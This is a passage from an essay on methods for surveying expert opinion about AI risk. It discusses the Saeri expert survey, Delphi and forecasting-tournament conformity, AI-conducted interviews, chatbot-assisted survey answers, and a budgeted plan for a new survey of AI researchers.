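Saeri and colleagues ran their survey of 24 risks this way between September and November 2025, with 272 experts from 37 countries. They invited 826 people directly or on a colleague's recommendation, and 20% of these completed the survey. Other participants volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm such as a global collapse of democracy. Assuming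 that organisations and governments take no new measures against the risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030. Such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction, so these figures do not conflict with ESPAI's 5%.

The study also asked everyone which three risks concerned them most. The answers only partly matched the ranking by severity.

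| Rank | By average severity (1–5) | By share of experts naming it among their top three concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dangerous capabilities (3.49) | Weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) |
| 2 | Competitive dynamics (3.49) | Power centralization (23.5%) |
| 3 | Weapons and cyberattacks (3.49) | Disinformation and influence (22.1%) |
| 4 | Power centralization (3.47) | Loss of consensus reality (21.6%) |
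| 5 | False information (3.44) | Dangerous capabilities (21.6%) |

The largest mismatch that Saeri and colleagues mention is overreliance on AI, which ranked eighth among concerns but twentieth by severity. To explain such mismatches, they suggest that some risks outside people's expertise come to mind easily, and that people care about harms the severity scale misses. Overreliance fits the second explanation well, because a gradual loss of skill or independence among millions of people is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

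The two rankings also came from different groups of people. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one, while all 272 could name any risk as a concern. People who chose to specialise in a risk may rate it as more severe than outsiders would. The team could separate these explanations by comparing the concerns and severity ratings of the same people, such as the 111 who claimed expertise in overreliance. The exact order by severity means little, since the top five averages are within 0.05 points of one another.

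### Better information or pressure to agree

A Delphi study should produce better-informed answers, because participants can correct misunderstandings or hear new arguments. Some written comments show this happening. One expert decided "after further reflection" that governments and regulators were highly responsible for preventing AI from working worse for some groups than for others, because only they can set binding standards.

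But participants also saw charts of how everyone had answered, and someone who moves towards the middle of a chart may be giving in to the majority. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Not everyone gave in, and one participant wrote that they were surprised so few others saw a high risk of toxic content in arts and recreation. The team also pre-filled people's earlier answers in later rounds, which saved time but made it easier to leave an answer unchanged. A future study could show a random half of participants only the charts and the other half only the written reasons. If those who saw only the charts changed their answers just as much as those who saw only the reasons, much of the agreement would probably be conformity.

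Agreement can also appear to grow because people drop out. Suppose 70 of 100 participants are worried about a risk, and half of the other 30 drop out because they are tired of being in the minority. The worried share rises from 70% to 82% although nobody has changed their mind. In Saeri and colleagues' study, 79% of participants completed all three rounds, so dropouts could have noticeably affected the results. Reports should therefore give the first-round answers and show how much the participants who stayed to the end changed theirs.

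The XPT did much more to get people to argue. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters (80 superforecasters and 89 experts) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion over four months in 2022. (The ESPAI paper's figures for the tournament add up to 162.) The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In *The Extinction Tournament*, the blog Astral Codex Ten explains that team competition and cash prizes were supposed to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill, so that the two groups would converge.

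*Forecasting existential risks* (Karger and colleagues, 2023) describes "minimal convergence of beliefs" between experts and superforecasters. The experts' median probability of extinction caused by AI was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups were similarly accurate on short-term questions, so those results have not settled which was right.

This result makes it hard to attribute the disagreement to haste or unfamiliarity with the other side's arguments, which could plausibly explain some of the differences in an ordinary survey. It also suggests that pressure to conform was not strong enough to override people's views. However, the prizes gave people little reason to be accurate about extinction, because nobody can score a forecast for 2100 in time to pay the winner.

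The XPT and a Delphi study both measure what people think after hearing from others, and most AI researchers have not been through a similar process. The answers participants gave before hearing from others are therefore a better guide to what the field thinks now. Their final answers are more useful for learning which disagreements remain after discussion.

### Interviews conducted by AI models

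Interviewing thousands of people used to be too expensive, but an AI model can now interview every respondent. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) notes that participants can open a link and talk without scheduling a time, which should appeal to busy researchers. The paper also warns that the AI may ask shallow follow-up questions or misunderstand the answers.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) made what they describe as the first direct comparison of data from AI and human interviewers. They randomly assigned university students to a text chat with either an AI or one of two trained, non-expert human interviewers, and analysed 41 interviews. The AI and human interviewers followed the same guide, which covered times when students had needed help with their studies. Students knew whether their interviewer was an AI or a human.

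| | AI (20 interviews) | Human (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Median length | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Questions answered, on average | 31 | 14 |
| Text written by the student, on average | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average length of an answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| How specific the answers were (1–5) | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

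The AI collected more text mainly because it wrote a question in 3 seconds, while a person took 39. Students may have given the human interviewers longer answers, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in how specific the answers were could also be due to chance, although the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of up to about 0.7 points. The clearest weakness of the AI interviews is that students skipped questions. They may have found it less awkward to ignore a machine, or grown tired of its many follow-up questions. The team also had to discard the first day's four AI interviews because the system had repeated itself and, in one case, written long off-topic passages.

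These results probably understate what AI interviewers can do, because the team used a small model that ran on its own computers. Typing also puts human interviewers at a disadvantage, because they cannot build trust through tone of voice. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) found that AI voice interviewers already outperform older automated phone systems, but still make transcription errors, detect emotion poorly and follow up unevenly.

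Interviewing students about their studies is also an easier test than interviewing AI researchers about AI. Someone at an AI company may not want to tell a rival's model about their doubts, and the interviews that Anthropic released showed how easily others can identify the speaker. Running a model on the research team's own computers, as Guven and colleagues did, would partly solve this problem. An AI interviewer would also make it easier to test how much interviewers influence answers. A team could randomly assign people to a version that sounds worried about AI or one that sounds sceptical, and compare the answers.

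AI models can also be used to answer a study's questions. Guven and colleagues held their interviews on campus partly because people increasingly use AI to answer online studies, which they call a recognized threat to data quality. They cite earlier work on online platforms, which does not show how often experts use AI this way. AI researchers have access to the tools, and a $50 payment gives them a reason to finish quickly.

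Chatbot use by respondents is a particular concern for surveys of AI researchers, because a respondent who asks a chatbot for the chance that AI causes human extinction may get back ESPAI's published 5%. A new survey could then partly measure the old one's results. Written reasons no longer prove that someone has thought about a question, since a model can produce a fluent explanation in seconds. Survey teams can ask respondents whether they used AI, and can hold short live interviews with a random few to see whether they can explain their answers.

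### A plan for $150,000

Suppose a team has $150,000 and a list of 20,000 AI authors, about 15% of whom would answer an ordinary survey for $50. Inviting everyone would use up the budget, since about 3,000 people would answer. The plan below instead invites about 6,700 people chosen at random. It assumes that each interview costs $250, including payment for the interviewer and interviewee, and that 60% of the non-respondents approached again accept $400.

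| Step | People | Cost | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive interviews | 20 | $5,000 | Whether people understand the draft questions as intended |
| Survey | 1,000 answers | $50,000 | What people who readily answer think, and how far wording changes it |
| Follow-up interviews | 60 | $15,000 | What the answers mean, and how common misreadings are |
| Larger payments to past non-respondents | 180 of 300 approached | $72,000 | Whether people who ignored the survey think differently |
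| Second coder and AI interviews | – | $8,000 | Whether the coding is reliable, and whether cheaper interviews give similar results |

With 1,000 answers, the margin of error for a view that about half of respondents hold is three percentage points. If the team gives half the respondents a different wording of a question, it has an 80% chance of detecting a nine-point difference between the two groups. The team should ask everyone the few most important questions, because splitting the sample further would make the comparisons much weaker.

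For the follow-up interviews, the team would draw 40 people at random and 20 from those with extreme or contradictory answers. If a tenth of respondents misread a question in the same way, the random 40 would almost certainly include at least one of them. Forty interviews would be too few to measure precisely how common a misreading is, since an estimate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. An AI interviewer could put the same questions to several hundred other respondents. Before relying on its results, the team could compare them with those from the 40 interviews.

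Almost half the budget, $72,000, goes to people who ignored the original invitation. Spending that money on another 1,440 ordinary answers would only reduce the survey's margin of error from three percentage points to two, and would add no information about the 85% who don't respond. With answers from 180 of these nonrespondents, the team would have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point difference between people who answered readily and people who needed the larger payment. It could also combine the two groups to estimate opinion across the whole list, with a margin of error of about six points. That margin holds only if the 120 people who refused $400 think like the 180 who accepted, so the team should report the number of refusals beside it.

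A team with half the money should keep all 20 cognitive interviews and roughly halve everything else. The margin of error on the combined estimate would grow to about nine points, but the team would still hear from people an ordinary survey misses.
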